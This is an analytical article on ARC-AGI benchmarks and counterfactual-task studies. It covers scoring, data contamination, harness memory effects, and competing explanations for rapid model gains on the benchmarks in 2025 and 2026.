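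### Changing the rules of familiar tasks

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues took tasks that models had certainly been trained on and changed a rule in each. For example, 45 + 36 is 81 in base ten and 82 in base nine. The steps are the same, except that a carry occurs at nine instead of ten. Other tests swapped the starting squares of knights and bishops in chess, or numbered the items in a Python list from 1 instead of 0. Across 11 tasks, GPT-4 and other models usually did better than chance under the changed rule but much worse than under the familiar one.

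If a model scores lower on an altered task, such as addition in base nine, than on the usual version, the drop shows that practice with the usual version contributed to the original score. The model may still have done more than memorise answers, because people who understand addition also make more mistakes in base nine.

Later tests showed that the cause of a drop in performance can be hard to identify. In 2024 Lewis and Mitchell gave GPT models letter puzzles in shuffled alphabets, where the letter after b might be k, and the models did much worse than people. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that these puzzles require counting along an unfamiliar sequence, which GPT-4 did badly. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code solved them about as well as people did. The original failure may therefore have come from poor counting rather than an inability to follow a new rule.

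All of these models are far behind current ones. Repeating the tests now would raise a different problem, because the altered rules have been public for years and newer models may have been trained on them.

### Chollet's argument and the three versions of ARC-AGI

François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a fixed task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can reach any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A chess program can beat every human player and still be unable to learn draughts. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, was a first attempt at such a test.

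In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, each task has its own hidden rule, such as keeping only the largest shape in a grid and turning it red. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, in which the rule has turned the first grid into the second. The solver then has two attempts to produce the right output for a new grid (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

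Version 3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player gets no instructions and must discover the controls, rules and goal by acting.

| | Version 1 (2019) | Version 2 (2025) | Version 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the solver gets | Solved examples and a new grid | Solved examples and a new grid | A game with no instructions |
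| Size | Up to 30 × 30 cells, 10 colours | Up to 30 × 30 cells, 10 colours | 64 × 64 cells, 16 colours |
| Main difficulty | Finding a rule | Finding a rule with several steps | Finding the rules and the goal by acting |
| Typical time for people | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 8 minutes for a successful attempt |
| Score | Share of tasks solved | Share of tasks solved | Actions needed, compared with people |

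The hidden rule is θ in the notation of the first section. Versions 1 and 2 supply solved examples for inferring it, whereas in version 3 the player has to generate the evidence.

All three versions are meant to rely only on what Chollet and colleagues call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object and simple geometry. The designers of version 3 also avoided words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. For example, two games that each needed 100 lines of code would be too similar if 90 lines were enough to solve both. This test compares the games with one another, so it does not show how similar they are to a model's training data.

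### Public and private tasks

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, publishes some tasks to demonstrate the format and keeps others for scoring. Version 2 has 120 semi-private tasks, which companies' models receive over the internet at some risk of a leak, and 120 private tasks for competition entries that run offline. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic's terms required Anthropic to retain the questions.

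Keeping test tasks secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but it doesn't prevent the model from being trained on similar tasks. A developer could have a model write millions of new puzzles in the same style, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this, whether deliberate or accidental, has affected versions 1 and 2 of ARC-AGI, whose public and private tasks are very similar.

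Evidence from Chollet and colleagues shows that Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model from 2025, had learned the format of the ARC benchmark in training. The prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours the benchmark uses. This doesn't show how many similar puzzles the model had trained on, and the researchers could not measure how much the exposure helped.

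Version 3 makes this kind of preparation harder. It has 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private games, and the hidden games are more difficult and mostly use different mechanics. ARC Prize reported that one prize-winning competitor found results on the public games to be an unreliable guide to the leaderboard score.

An early experiment in *ARC-AGI-3* shows that preparing a model for some games can fail to help it in others. Researchers used three public games to design harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and manages its memory and tools, and then tested them on the other public games. In one game, a harness from Duke University raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%. In another, the model scored 0% with or without it. The model could clearly read the screen and use the controls, so it had lacked a suitable strategy in the first game. The strategy that people built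 into the harness did not carry over to the second.

### How version 3 scores actions

Suppose the typical successful human player needs h actions to complete a level and the model needs a actions. The model's score for that level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

A model that needs twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. The upper limit prevents a lucky shortcut on one level from dominating the result. Only moves in the game count, so thinking longer between them does not lower the score.

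Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15, and the total cannot exceed the combined weight of the levels completed. A model that completes only the first three levels, taking twice the human number of actions on each, scores 25% on each level and (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 25% = 10% for the game.

To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used about five times the human number of actions on a level. Any completed level therefore earns at least about 4%, and a model that finished every game as slowly as the limit allows would score about 4% overall. The scores below 1% at launch therefore mean that models were failing to complete most levels.

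A score of 100% does not represent the average person. ARC Prize accepted a game if at least two of its ten testers finished it, and h is roughly the median among those who completed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

### The record from 2025 to 2026

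OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on version 2 in May 2025. This result was cited at the time as a sign that models were far from general intelligence, for example in *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%. The table shows even faster progress on version 3. Most of the table's figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the rest from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The adapted set-up lets a model keep more of its earlier work between moves.

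| Model | Date | Version 2 | Version 3, standard | Version 3, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | May 2025 | 3% | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | March 2026 | | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4% | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 93.8% | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% |
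| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Zvi Mowshowitz reported a standard score of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and Faisal reported 81.2% in December. ARC Prize's list gives the model 97.7% without a label, but that is too high to be the standard score.

The winning score on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in the 2025 competition to 91.25% in 2026, when the winning entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the rise, because the 2026 entries were tested offline and could not send the questions to anyone. Their designers could still have trained them on similar puzzles.

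### What the model can remember between moves

The gap between the two set-ups comes from how they handle memory. In the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up uses the company's own tools to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to summarise the history when it gets too long.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the test harness. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much. The Decoder's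 *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its uniform settings as the fairest way to compare models. By September, however, ARC Prize was publishing both kinds of result.

Memory affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. The model scored 96.7% in the adapted set-up with its reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% in the standard set-up with the effort at its maximum. The adapted scores are probably more informative for a test of learning, because a person playing a new game also remembers what happened a minute ago, and a test can't measure how well a model learns the rules if the model has to rediscover them at each move.

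### Three explanations for the rise

The scores alone do not show how the models solved these tasks. The models may have learned the new rules during the test, trained on similar tasks beforehand, or combined operations they already knew. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Learning at test time | Scores depend on evidence from the task itself, and the gains extend to unfamiliar kinds of puzzle |
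| Training on similar tasks | Gains are largest in the benchmark's own format, and models know some rules before they have seen evidence for them |
| Combining familiar operations | Models can handle new combinations of known mechanics but fail when a mechanic is itself new |

### Evidence for learning at test time

The cleanest evidence comes from CompressARC, a very small system described by Chollet and colleagues, which starts from random weights and trains only on the puzzle it has to solve. It solved 20% of the version 1 evaluation tasks and 4% of the version 2 tasks. Earlier training cannot explain these successes, although the system's designers chose an architecture that suited such puzzles. Test-time training, which adjusts a pretrained model's weights using a new task's examples, also produced the winning scores in the 2024 and 2025 competitions.

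During a test, large models mostly learn from their context. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests guesses about a game with short series of actions, then saves the confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files. The system scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. This is learning during the test, but one of the selected submissions for each version of the benchmark used weights trained by reinforcement learning, so earlier practice may also have helped.

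GPT-6 Astra also kept a compact record of each game, with notes such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". Since its weights were the same in both set-ups, the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% must depend on what it could retain from the game. The gap therefore shows that the model uses information from the game. It does not show that the model learns a rule it has never met, because recognising a familiar kind of game also requires evidence. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model's use of symbolic descriptions impressive and says the key unknown is how robust it is.

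Action counts are ambiguous in the same way. ARC Prize found that, at maximum effort in the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. This could mean that it learns faster than people or that it had less to learn. Chollet's definition of intelligence accounts for prior knowledge and practice, but the version 3 score counts only actions within the game. A model that had trained on a million similar games would therefore look like a very efficient learner.

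Comparing the number of actions a model takes on its first attempt at a game with the smallest possible number would help test whether the game is new to it. *ARC-AGI-3* estimates this minimum for players who already understand a game, and the difference between it and people's best first attempts shows how much exploration the game requires. A model that came close to the minimum on its first attempt would hardly have explored, which would suggest that it recognised the rules.

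### Evidence for training on similar tasks

Claude Opus 5 was developed after version 3 became public, and it nearly quadrupled the previous record on the standard set-up. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this result with those on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller, and it was statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3.

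In one Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before it made a move, so it must have inferred them from the opening screen and prior knowledge. In another puzzle, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on the genre, though Witness results cannot establish what data Anthropic used.

Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind version 3, replied that the weaker result could be an isolated case. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some version 3 games, despite being far behind overall. Opus 5 improved across Witness as a whole, which Ning accepts as a sign of broader progress. Two puzzles are too few to settle the disagreement, but the smaller gain on Witness is some evidence that part of the rise on version 3 was specific to its format.

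High scores on version 2 also do not guarantee high scores on version 3. In ARC Prize's list, Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 81.7% and 83.9% on version 2, but 2.55% and 72.44% on version 3. If version 2 measured a general ability to learn new tasks, the gap on version 3 would be surprising. Training on version 2's format could explain it, but so could a difference in how well the two models keep track of a long game. The list also omits the set-up used for each score.

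Exposure to the format alone is not enough. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that language models answering without intermediate reasoning still did badly on version 1 in March 2026, although hundreds of that version's tasks had been public since 2019. The best models have also made progress that practice on grid puzzles could not produce. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team relates the 2026 results to advances in mathematics, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Training on similar tasks may therefore have sped up the rise in ARC-AGI scores without being its main cause.

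### Evidence for combining familiar operations

The design of version 3 favours this explanation. The games use only basic ideas such as objects, collisions and symmetry, and later levels are harder because they combine what the player learned in earlier ones. A hidden game can therefore lie outside the support of a model's training tasks even though every part of it is familiar, as in the parity tasks with a missing pair.

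GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in one game fits this description. ARC Prize also tested it in a harness where it could write and run code. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the patrols. Route-finding is a standard programming exercise, so the model was probably assembling known methods to fit the rules it had discovered. The code does not show whether it could have handled a mechanic it had no ready method for.

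The Witness puzzle on which Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor is slight evidence on the other side, since a model that combined known mechanics freely should not have had trouble with an unusual combination. A better test would use many matched pairs of games, in which one game combines common mechanics in a new way and the other uses an unfamiliar mechanic. Designers would have to make both games equally long and equally difficult for people. They would also need to establish that the mechanic was unfamiliar to the model, which raises the problem of undisclosed training data again on a smaller scale.

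ARC-AGI-3 has little room left to test the strongest models. ARC Prize also notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas as well as applying known ones.
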